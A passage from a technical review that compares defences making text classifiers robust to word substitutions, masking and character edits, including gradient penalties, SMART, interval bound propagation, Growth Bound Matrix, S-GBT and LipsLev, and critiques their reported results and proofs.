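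Jukić and Šnajder also corrupted up to 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test texts. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025) describes this corruption as masking individual words, so it is again random noise. JacHess had the highest score for every model, but it also scored higher on clean text. The drop in score after corruption better separates resistance to corruption from that initial advantage. In the table, the corruption results are assumed to come from the version with unlabelled texts, which the paper also uses in its ablations.

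| Model | No penalty: clean | 20% corrupted | Loss | JacHess: clean | 20% corrupted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 67.1 | 8.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 5.4 |
| OPT-125m | 69.4 | 61.3 | 8.1 | 73.9 | 70.4 | 3.5 |
| OPT-1.3b | 82.6 | 74.3 | 8.3 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 4.4 |
| OPT-6.7b | 84.4 | 78.7 | 5.7 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 86.8 | 78.6 | 8.2 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 6.6 |

The gradient penalty roughly halves the loss for the two smaller OPT models, but for OPT-6.7b, its entire advantage on corrupted text was already present on clean text.

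Penalising the derivatives of only the final class scores, as earlier work on images did, achieved much less. With 20% corruption, penalising first derivatives raised BERT's score from 67.1 to 68.0, and penalising second derivatives as well raised it to 68.4. On clean text, BERT averaged 76.4 with no Hessian terms, 78.3 with ten per layer and 75.4 with fifty. Jukić and Šnajder attribute the drop at fifty to excessive smoothing.

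Calibration also improved, as measured by the Brier score, the mean squared distance between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes (lower is better). The score fell from 0.213 to 0.184 for BERT and from 0.167 to 0.089 for LLaMA-2-7b. Some of this fall comes from more accurate predictions, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

### Where a penalty becomes adversarial training

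Instead of calculating a derivative, a training procedure can look for the small shift that changes the output most. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add this penalty when they fine-tune a pretrained model:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x̃ᵢ), f(xᵢ) )

Here xᵢ holds the embeddings of a training text, x̃ᵢ is a shifted copy, and D measures how far apart the model's class probabilities for the two are (a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence). No coordinate of x̃ᵢ may differ from xᵢ by more than ε, which Jiang and colleagues set at 0.00001.

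For each batch, the procedure adds tiny random noise to the embeddings, takes one step in the direction that increases D fastest, and clips the result to within ε. Then it updates the model's weights to reduce both the ordinary error and D. The noise is necessary because D is at its minimum when the two inputs are identical, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction for the step.

This looks like adversarial training, and for very small shifts the difference between an attack and a penalty does almost vanish. If an attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the worst error is approximately

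max ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + ε ‖∂ℓ/∂x‖₂

The right-hand side has the same form as the objective Li and colleagues used, with ε in place of λ and x in place of h. To a first approximation, their penalty with λ = 0.01 is adversarial training against shifts of length 0.01 in the hidden layer.

The approximation fails once ε is large enough for the gradient to change noticeably within the permitted region. Training then depends on how the model behaves at the shifted points and how well the search finds the ones the model handles badly, so the method no longer acts as a penalty on the gradient at x. SMART uses ε = 0.00001 and a single step, so it still acts as a gradient penalty.

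SMART also differs from standard adversarial training in that it compares the model's output at the shifted input with its output at x, not with the label. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 at x and everywhere nearby. The smoothness penalty is then zero, but adversarial training still has a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, which pushes the probability up. Where the model is confidently wrong at x, the smoothness penalty on its own favours the same wrong prediction throughout the neighbourhood.

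Jiang and colleagues report that SMART achieves better accuracy on unaltered text than adversarial training on embeddings. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, SMART reached 91.1% on the inference task MNLI, compared with 90.6% for FreeLB, one such adversarial method. SMART combines the smoothness penalty with a second component that keeps each update from changing the model's predictions too much. Removing the penalty lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 85.6% to 84.8%, close to the 84.5% from ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the gain on that task came from the penalty. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, SMART kept nearly all of its gain without the penalty, scoring 70.8%, compared with 71.2% for full SMART and 63.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

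There is less evidence on robustness. Jiang and colleagues raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% on ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool existing models. However, these problems are new texts, not slightly altered versions of texts the model had classified correctly. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) note this reliance on human-written tests and offer a benchmark based on 14 kinds of attack, with results checked by people. All the language models and robust training methods they tested were far less accurate on it than on unaltered text.

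### A synonym is a jump

The main objection to all these penalties is that words are separate points in embedding space. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the change in the margin depends on the gradient along the whole line between their embeddings. A penalty at the training texts measures the gradient only at or very near the ends of that line.

A made-up example shows how badly this can go. Let t run from 0 at "perfect" to 1 at "spotless", and let the margin in favour of "positive" be

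m(t) = 2 − 4 / (1 + exp(−40(t − 0.5)))

The margin is almost exactly 2 at "perfect" and −2 at "spotless", so the swap flips the prediction. But at both words the slope is less than a millionth and the second derivative is also close to zero, because the drop happens around the midpoint, where there is no word. A Jacobian penalty, a Hessian penalty and SMART's search would all treat this model as nearly perfectly smooth.

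The distance between a word and its substitute can be much larger than the shifts that SMART considers. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) allows substitutes up to 0.5 away in GloVe, a widely used table of word embeddings with 300 numbers each. Moving each of 300 coordinates by 0.00001 covers a distance of about 0.00017, which is about 3,000 times less. Embedding tables differ in scale, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

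Curvature also matters more when an attacker changes several words. If each swap covers a distance of 0.5, then k swaps cover 0.5√k. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of at most 2 in any direction, the first-order term contributes at most 0.5 for one swap and 1.5 for nine. The second-order term contributes at most 0.25 for one swap and 2.25 for nine, so it becomes the larger of the two. This is an argument for penalising the Hessian, but the curvature must be small along the whole path. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian is zero almost everywhere in convolutional networks with ReLU activations and max-pooling. These networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients change only at the boundaries between the linear pieces.

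If training can change the embeddings, it can also lower the penalty without making the model harder to fool. For example, doubling every embedding and halving the weights of the layer that takes them as input halves the gradient, but it also doubles the distance between synonyms, so all predictions stay the same. Freezing the embeddings prevents this rescaling.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that gradient and Lipschitz penalties developed for images are less effective for text because text is discrete. They also criticise the common alternative of training the embeddings of synonyms to lie close together. This makes a synonym swap change the input less, rather than making the model less sensitive to changes in its input. Chai and colleagues argue that it helps against word substitution but not against edits to characters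 or whole sentences. They add that too strong a regulariser can harm accuracy on unaltered text, while one that is too weak achieves little. These claims come from their review of earlier work, which cites no comparison of gradient penalties on text, so they are plausible but not established.

The JacHess results partly answer this objection. Masking a word also moves the input to a distant point, yet a penalty applied at unmasked texts still reduced the damage for four of the five models. Trained networks are perhaps less extreme than the example above, and smoothing them around many texts may also smooth them at some of the points in between. The penalty may therefore still help, although the objection rules out a guarantee.

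### A test under word substitution

Li, Jukić and Jiang and their colleagues did not report results under a word substitution attack, but Bouri and colleagues did for a related method. It penalises upper bounds on the derivatives over all inputs, not just their values at the training texts. One version penalises only the bound on the first derivatives, and another, S-GBT, also penalises a bound on the second derivatives.

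The theoretical case for also penalising curvature is weak. The proposed bound on the change in output is the sum of a first-order term and a second-order term. But the limit on the first derivatives already holds everywhere along the path between two inputs, so the first-order term is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only loosen it. Penalising curvature might still help training, but experiments would need to test this.

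Bouri and colleagues trained convolutional networks (CNNs) and recurrent networks (BiLSTMs) on IMDB film reviews and on Yahoo! Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics. Under PWWS, the greedy attack with WordNet synonyms, the CNN for IMDB kept 0.6% accuracy after standard training and 76.3% with the first-order penalty, which didn't reduce clean accuracy at all. That is a far larger effect than any of the masking experiments found. The second-order penalty seems to improve matters further, but clean accuracy falls:

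| Dataset and network | Clean: first-order | Clean: S-GBT | Under PWWS, as reported: first-order | Under PWWS, as reported: S-GBT | S-GBT converted to all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% | 88.4% | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 72.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 73.0% | 66.4% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58.4% |

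The paper measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so S-GBT can score 88.6% under attack but only 63.3% on clean text. The last column multiplies the two figures to give the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly both before and during the attack.

If the first-order results use the same definition, they convert to 68.8%, 68.8%, 48.2% and 48.9%, and S-GBT is ahead in three of the four cases. However, the first-order penalty and all the other defences in the comparison score lower under attack than on clean text in every setting, as would be expected if their figures already counted all texts. If so, the first-order figures should be compared as reported with the last column, and the second-order penalty makes the models worse in all four cases.

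## Do penalties on worst-case sensitivity protect against synonym substitution?

A gradient penalty can miss a sudden drop between two words, such as the one between "perfect" and "spotless" in the made-up example. An objective that limits the steepest slope anywhere, or the largest possible change in the output, would capture that drop. The first-order penalty that did so well on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers is one such objective. The main alternative is an older method, interval bound propagation, which can prove that no permitted synonym changes a prediction.

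### Boxes around synonyms

Interval bound propagation bounds how much each value inside a network can change when an attacker may replace every word. The method came from work on images. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to synonyms, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) independently adapted it to characters as well as words.

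Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "perfect" at (0.8, 0.3), "flawless" at (0.9, 0.4) and "spotless" at (0.5, 0.6).

1. Draw the smallest box that contains the word and all its substitutes. Here the first number runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second from 0.3 to 0.6.
2. Push the box through the first layer. If the layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, the centre of the box gives 0.95, and the output can move from there by at most 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.55. The result lies between 0.40 and 1.50.
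3. Apply the activation function to both ends of the interval, which is enough if the function never decreases.
4. Repeat for each layer up to the class scores. If the correct class still beats every rival in the worst case, no combination of substitutes can flip the prediction.

The three words score 1.3, 1.4 and 0.4. The upper limit of 1.50 comes from a corner of the box where there is no word, so the interval is slightly too wide. The method still yields a proof because the interval always contains the score of every word in the box.

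The median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions, but a single pass of interval bound propagation bounds the model's output on all of them. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

Training then minimises a mixture of the ordinary error and the error at the worst end of the final interval:

minimise (1 − κ) ℓ + κ ℓ_upper

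Adversarial training searches for the worst version of a text and may miss it, so it can underestimate the worst error. ℓ_upper can only overestimate it. Training with κ above zero teaches the network to resist substitutions and also to keep its intervals narrow enough for the proof to succeed. Jia and colleagues report these results for a convolutional network on IMDB, where data augmentation means adding four randomly altered copies of each review:

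| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bound propagation | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last network, the true worst-case accuracy on these 1,000 reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. Few results about robustness to text changes are this precise. The guarantee covers only one list of substitutes, at most eight neighbours per word in the counter-fitted embeddings, and training for it lowered clean accuracy to 81%, compared with 89% after standard training. The network scored only 86% on its training reviews, and making it wider or deeper didn't fix the underfitting.

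Depth is a bigger obstacle, because interval bounds can loosen at every layer. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for two quantities depending on the same word. If two hidden units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. If every layer doubles the width in this way, twelve layers multiply it by 4,096. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the interval method gave no usable result for BERT. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on intervals of this kind, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

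### A ceiling on every slope

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit slopes instead of tracking intervals. Let F be a network, or part of one, with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. A Growth Bound Matrix M for F has one entry per pair of output and input, and satisfies

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ (x)| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every permitted input x

If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the mean value theorem then limits the change in each output:

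|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

The training objective adds up all the entries:

minimise (1 − β) × cross-entropy + β × Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Cross-entropy is the usual error, −ln p, and β sets the balance.

Suppose the margin in favour of the correct class is F = 3 tanh(x₁) − 0.5x₂. The slope of tanh is steepest at zero, where it equals 1, so the entries of M, the largest absolute slopes in each coordinate, are 3 and 0.5. At the input (2, −1) the margin is 3.39. If a synonym shifts the input by (−0.5, 0.4), the margin can fall by at most 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.7. That leaves at least 1.69, so the prediction cannot change. The margin actually falls by only 0.38, because the curve is nearly flat around x₁ = 2. A penalty on the gradient at this input would use the local slope of 0.21 in the first coordinate, whereas M uses the maximum slope of 3.

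With β = 0.1, the objective for this one text is 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.380. If the model ignores x₂, the margin drops to 2.89 and the cross-entropy rises to 0.054, but the entries add up to only 3, so the objective falls to 0.349. The penalty therefore makes the model ignore inputs that contribute little to the fit.

The sum of row i is the most that output i can change when every coordinate moves by at most 1, so it is a Lipschitz constant for that way of measuring distance. (Bouri and Saoud claim that the largest single entry would do, which is a mistake. For F = x₁ + x₂ every entry is 1, but moving both coordinates by 1 changes F by 2.)

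For a convolutional network, M follows directly from the weights. Each filter slides along the text and multiplies the embeddings of three to five neighbouring words by its weights, so the slope for a coordinate cannot exceed the largest weight the filter can apply to it. The Growth Bound Matrix penalty here is therefore a penalty on the size of the filter weights, which is one measure of capacity. For an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and has gates that control what it remembers, the slopes depend on the input, so an algorithm has to bound each gate in turn.

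Unlike interval training, this objective needs no list of synonyms. Bouri and Saoud regard that as an advantage, since attackers can choose their own substitutes. A list is needed only for a proof, because the bound on the output depends on how large δ can be.

### What the experiments report

Bouri and Saoud trained convolutional networks and BiLSTMs (LSTMs that read the text in both directions) on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, with frozen GloVe embeddings. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly drawn test texts per dataset. In the table, the two Growth Bound Matrix rows are their IMDB results. The other six rows come from an earlier comparison by Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*:

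| Network | Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Standard | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| CNN | Interval bound propagation | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| CNN | Triplet training | 88.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| CNN | Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| BiLSTM | Standard | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| BiLSTM | Interval bound propagation | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
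| BiLSTM | Triplet training | 87.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| BiLSTM | Growth Bound Matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

If the reported figures are accurate, the penalty raises the CNN's accuracy under PWWS from almost zero to 76.3% on IMDB and from 6.8% to 66.2% on Yahoo! Answers, and slightly raises clean accuracy on both.

The comparison with interval bound propagation is less clear than the paper's bold type suggests. On the CNN, the new method leads by 0.4 points under PWWS, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 2.6 points either way for 1,000 texts. Its main advantage there is in clean accuracy, where it leads by 8.5 points. On the BiLSTM, it leads by nine points under PWWS as well.

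Bouri and Saoud don't seem to have rerun the competing methods, since their figures for standard training, interval bound propagation and three other defences match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal. Bouri and Saoud's table omits triplet training, the method Yang and colleagues proposed, which did best in that earlier comparison. Triplet training pulls each word's embedding towards those of its synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen other words, so a swap barely moves the input. The pushing matters because chains of synonyms can connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues considered giving linked words a single embedding, 19,122 of 50,000 words would have ended up in one group, including "good" and "bad".

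On IMDB, triplet training beats the Growth Bound Matrix by 1.4 to 4.8 points under PWWS and the genetic attack, but loses under PSO. On Yahoo! Answers, the Growth Bound Matrix is ahead for the CNN (66.2% versus 65.1% under PWWS) and slightly behind for the BiLSTM (67.0% versus 67.8%). Even setting aside doubts about the set-up, the sensitivity penalty is therefore about level with a method that does not penalise sensitivity. However, triplet training needs the synonym list, and it was tested against attacks that use the same kind of list.

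The PSO column looks odd. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, PSO is about as damaging as the other two attacks whatever the defence, and accuracy on IMDB is never higher under PSO than under the genetic attack. With the Growth Bound Matrix, accuracy is 84.3% under PSO, compared with 76.6% and 77.8% under the genetic attack. Perhaps the penalty is unusually good against PSO, but the attack may also have run with different settings. Yang and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word, within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings, in all their experiments. Bouri and Saoud state the same two limits but also say that PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet and PSO from HowNet. If the attacks used different lists in the two papers, the rows aren't comparable, and the largest gains that Bouri and Saoud highlight, 8.4 and 8.8 points, are both under PSO.

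None of this accounts for the main result. An undefended network's accuracy collapses under these attacks in every paper that tests one, and freezing the embeddings doesn't prevent this. Yang and colleagues trained a CNN on frozen GloVe embeddings and measured 0.9% accuracy under PWWS. A rise to 76% is too large to be noise, but it needs a replication in which one team runs every defence against the same attack.

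### Other architectures, and the cost of training

S4 is a state space model, a network that reads a text in order and updates its memory by a fixed linear rule. With standard training it reached 88.1% clean accuracy on IMDB but did badly under attack. Bouri and Saoud report that with the penalty its accuracy was 49.4% under PWWS, 42.6% under PSO and 52.6% under TextFooler, the best results for S4. The penalty also nearly halved the sum of the matrix entries, from 7,375 to 4,219. Under PWWS the model still misclassified about half the texts, whereas the BiLSTM trained with the same penalty kept 76.8% accuracy. PSO was the most damaging of the three attacks on S4, which makes its weakness against the CNN and the BiLSTM harder to understand.

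The most striking figure comes from a network that reads BERT's output in place of GloVe embeddings. On 500 IMDB reviews it kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, with a clean accuracy of 92.1%. An ordinary BERT classifier kept 10.3%. The best competing defence, Text-CRS, which bases its prediction on many randomly altered copies of a text, kept 84.4%, and the best form of adversarial training in the table 45.3%. (InfoBERT, which limits the information a model keeps, managed 19.0%.)

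That result deserves some suspicion, because BERT serves as a frozen embedding layer and the penalty applies only to the smaller network on top. Nothing in the objective limits how far BERT's output moves when a synonym replaces a word, so the smaller network would have to absorb the whole movement while losing only 1.5 points. This is possible, and a simple check would be to test the defended model on adversarial reviews that fool an ordinary BERT classifier. That test doesn't depend on how well the attack's search works against the defended model.

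Training on IMDB was faster with the Growth Bound Matrix than with interval bound propagation. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 25 seconds instead of 4 minutes 53 seconds for the BiLSTM, and 2 seconds instead of 5 for the CNN. Part of the difference on the BiLSTM arises because interval bound propagation follows the bounds through every word of the review, while the Growth Bound Matrix doesn't.

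### Is anything certified?

In their introduction, Bouri and Saoud claim "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. These figures come from the BiLSTM results under the PSO attack, where their method scores 84.3% and interval bound propagation scores 67.6%. Accuracy under one attack does not prove that the model resists other substitutions. The paper reports no certified accuracy for any network, only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

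For the BiLSTM, the published matrix M couldn't bound the effect of substituting words at any position in the text. An LSTM applies a cell to each word in turn, and each cell passes a hidden state and a cell state to the next. Bouri and Saoud compute M only for the last cell in each reading direction. This bounds the effect of the last word read and of the states arriving from the previous cell, but not how much changes to the other words, up to 511 of them, have already altered those states. If each step multiplied a disturbance by 0.9, a change made 100 words earlier would have almost disappeared. If each step multiplied it by 1.1, it would have grown almost 14,000-fold. Multiplying the matrices of successive cells wouldn't give the missing bound, because M describes only the hidden state a cell produces and not the cell state it passes on.

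Penalising one cell may still help in practice, since all the cells share the same weights. The S4 matrix also covers a single step, so it has the same gap.

For the CNN, the matrix covers every word but stops at the pooling layer, which keeps each filter's strongest response. It leaves out the last layer, which turns these responses into class scores, so training can easily lower the penalty by rescaling weights. With ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero), halving every filter's weights and bias halves both the responses and the penalty, and doubling the last layer's weights restores the original scores, so no prediction changes. Bouri and Saoud report that the entries for the CNN fell from a total of 10,475 to 4,010, but rescaling could account for some of that fall. Weight decay, a mild penalty on the size of all weights, discourages it only a little. The accuracies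 under attack are better evidence than the totals, because rescaling alone cannot improve them.

Multiplying in the last layer's weights would complete the CNN's certificate, but the result would be looser than the certificate from interval bound propagation. Suppose an attacker replaces 40 words in a review, and each replacement can change a filter's response by at most 0.1. The Growth Bound Matrix adds up all 40 changes and allows the pooled response to move by 4. But no filter covers more than five words at a time, so the strongest response can't move by more than 0.5. Interval bound propagation recovers this limit because it bounds each position separately before taking the maximum. Bouri and Saoud criticise interval bound propagation as too conservative, but for a network with one convolutional layer and the same permitted shifts, its bound on each response is never wider than the one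 from their Growth Bound Matrix.

The size of the shifts is another difficulty. Jia and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both limit the distance between synonyms to 0.5, but they measure this distance in the counter-fitted embeddings that define the synonym list, and the classifier reads different vectors. Yang and colleagues report an average distance of 8.54 between words in the GloVe embeddings they use, so a permitted synonym may well be several units away, and each unit widens the bound.

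### Adding a limit on curvature

The successor method, S-GBT, keeps the Growth Bound Matrix and adds a table T of limits on the second derivatives, with |∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ for every input. Bouri and colleagues prove that

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

and train with cross-entropy + β × (sum of M) + γ × (sum of T).

In the example with F = 3 tanh(x₁) − 0.5x₂, the second derivative of 3 tanh never exceeds 2.31, so the quadratic term for the same synonym is ½ × 2.31 × 0.5² = 0.29. Adding this term raises the limit on the fall in the margin from 1.7 to 1.99, as the general argument predicts.

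A second-order bound can be useful if its first term uses the actual gradient at x, as in Taylor's theorem. At the input (2, −1) that gives 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.29 = 0.59, far closer to the true fall of 0.38. The proof in the S-GBT paper starts from this tighter expression but then loses the tightness by replacing the gradient at x with the worst gradient anywhere.

The penalty has no effect on a network with ReLU activations. The second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so T and its penalty are zero however sharply the network bends at its kinks. The sharper bound would also be false. For example, moving the input of a ReLU from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1, although the gradient at −1 and the second derivative on both sides of the kink are zero.

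Bouri and colleagues therefore changed the CNN's activation function to tanh. They kept max-pooling, which also has kinks wherever a different part of the text starts to give the strongest response. A synonym can easily cause such a change, so they recommend average pooling in their limitations section. Their CNN also differs from the earlier one in both its activation function and its penalty, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of penalising curvature.

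For the CNN it is doubtful whether the new term measures anything new. The formula for T is

Tᵢⱼₖ = 0.77 × Mᵢⱼ × Mᵢₖ

where 0.77 is the largest second derivative of tanh. Summed over j and k, this is 0.77 times the square of the sum of row i. A filter whose entries in M add up to 10 contributes 10 to the first penalty and 77 to the second. The second penalty thus presses on the same filter weights again, hardest on the largest filters, and a better result with it could simply mean that the first penalty had been too weak. Only for the LSTM does T contain information that M lacks.

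Bouri and colleagues again describe accuracies under attack as certified. Their headline is 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, which is the CNN's accuracy under PSO, 23.4 points above the Growth Bound Matrix. That figure again leaves out texts that the model misclassified before the attack. Multiplying it by clean accuracy, as for PWWS, gives about 57% of all texts. The paper prints none of the converted figures in the last column:

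| Dataset and network | Growth Bound Matrix under PSO | S-GBT under PSO, as reported | S-GBT clean accuracy | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3% | 92.3% | 79.4% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 67.3% | 90.7% | 63.3% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 66.4% | 59.6% |

The comparison again depends on whether Bouri and Saoud's 2025 percentages are shares of all texts or only of correctly classified ones. They describe their 1,000 texts as randomly sampled and mention no step that removes misclassified texts, which suggests the percentages are shares of all texts. Yang and colleagues, whose figures fill most of the same table, describe their sample in the same way. If the percentages are shares of all texts, the older and simpler penalty is ahead of S-GBT in all four rows, by ten points for the Yahoo CNN, and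 the genetic attack gives the same ranking. If the 2025 figures leave out misclassified texts, the Yahoo CNN's 67.3% falls to 49.0% and S-GBT leads in three of the four rows.

The S-GBT table also contains arithmetic errors. It lists a gain of 15.8 points for the Yahoo CNN under PWWS, but the two entries, 88.6% and 66.2%, differ by 22.4. It also lists a gain of 5.7 for the IMDB CNN, where the entries differ by 4.0. Both stated gains would be right if S-GBT had scored 82.0%, a number the paper gives elsewhere for the BiLSTM on IMDB.

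## Can a limit on how fast the output changes guarantee robustness to character edits?

The Growth Bound Matrix limits how much the output changes per unit of distance between embeddings. But an attacker who misspells words edits characters, so a guarantee against misspelling needs a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the margin can change per edited character.

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. The strings "f oolish" (an insertion), "folish" (a deletion) and "fo0lish" (a replacement) are each at distance 1 from "foolish". Swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits, so "fooilsh" is at distance 2.

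Insertions and deletions are a problem for any method that compares texts position by position. "Folish" lacks only one letter of "foolish", but five of the seven positions no longer match. Interval bound propagation, which draws a box around the possible embeddings at each position, also works poorly for replacements. If an attacker may change any one character, every position needs a box that holds the whole alphabet, and together these boxes contain every string of the same length. One workaround is to run each edited text through the network up to the pooling layer and draw the box there. For AG-News, a dataset of short news items on four topics, that can take 85,686 runs per text for a single edit, which is no quicker than checking every edited text.

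### A constant for every layer

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids both problems with a method called LipsLev. The network represents each character as an embedding of 150 numbers and slides 100 filters over windows of five or ten characters. It replaces negative responses with zero, sums each filter's responses over the whole text, and computes the class scores from these sums.

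Levenshtein distance applies only to characters, but inside the network the text is a sequence of vectors. LipsLev therefore uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which aligns two sequences, allowing gaps in either. Each pair of aligned vectors adds the length of their difference to a total, and a vector aligned with a gap adds its own length. The distance is the smallest total over all alignments. For the sequences (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2) it is 1, because the 1 can be aligned with a gap while the other numbers match. If every character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and "length" means the largest coordinate, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

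Each layer then gets its own constant:

1. Embeddings. Inserting or deleting a character costs the length of its embedding, and replacing it costs the distance between two embeddings. The constant M(E) is the largest of all these values.
2. Convolution. A filter bank with windows of q characters has one weight matrix for each position in the window, K₁ to K_q. As the window slides along, a character meets each matrix once, so M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where ‖Kᵢ‖ is the most that Kᵢ can stretch a vector.
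3. Removing negative responses and adding up the rest. Both steps have a constant of 1.
4. Class scores. The margin of class y over a rival class j weights the totals by w_y − w_j, so the constant is ‖w_y − w_j‖.

Multiplying the constants bounds the whole network. For two texts P and Q,

|margin(P) − margin(Q)| ≤ G × Levenshtein distance(P, Q), where G = ‖w_y − w_j‖ × M(K) × M(E)

Every additional convolutional layer adds another factor M(K).

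### From a margin to a certified radius

A change smaller than m/G cannot flip a prediction with margin m. The certified radius is the number of edits that provably cannot change the prediction. Edits come in whole numbers, so the radius is m/G rounded down. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest such value across the rival classes.

With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.3, but three could lower it to −0.7, so the certified radius is 2. A network trained without a constraint has a much larger constant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured G = 129 for one trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Dividing 2.3 by 129 gives 0.018, so the radius is zero, and certifying even one edit would require a margin above 129.

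LipsLev divides the output of every layer by that layer's constant throughout training, so G never exceeds 1. Larger weights therefore no longer produce larger margins, and training has to raise the margin relative to the constant, the ratio that determines the radius. This prevents the rescaling that weakens gradient penalties and the Growth Bound Matrix penalty. Rescaling the ordinary network's scores after training would also bring G down to 1, but it would shrink the margin by the same factor and leave the radius at zero.

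Adding λG to the training objective instead worked badly. These are the results on SST-2 validation texts with the Euclidean norm:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| Division by the constants | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

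The strongest penalty gives the highest certified accuracy, but the resulting network barely works as a classifier. Giving every text the same label would score 55.7% on both clean and certified accuracy. Against this baseline, 7.2% certified accuracy does little to justify losing 20.6 points of clean accuracy. The losses were 20.5 and 26.2 points with the other two norms that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried.

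### A gap in the proof

The constant for the convolution is correct for replacements but can be too small for insertions and deletions. Deleting a character moves its neighbours closer together, so the windows around the deletion contain new combinations of characters, which M(K) does not account for.

A small network is a counterexample to the published bound. Let "a" have the embedding 1 and "b" the embedding 0, and let a single filter have ten weights that alternate between +1 and −1. With a final weight of 1, the constants are 1, 10 and 1, so one edit should change the output by at most 10. For "ab" written ten times in a row, the output is the sum of the positive responses, which is 50. Deleting the sixth "a" lowers it to 35, a fall of 15. The mistake in the published proof is to choose the best alignment of the two texts separately for each of the filter's ten positions, when the same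 alignment has to be used for all of them.

The method can be repaired by counting every character that shifts within a window. This gives a constant that is valid for any single edit, but for windows of ten characters it can be up to 5.5 times as large as the original. Until someone makes this change, the certified accuracies that follow hold only for character replacements.

### What LipsLev certifies

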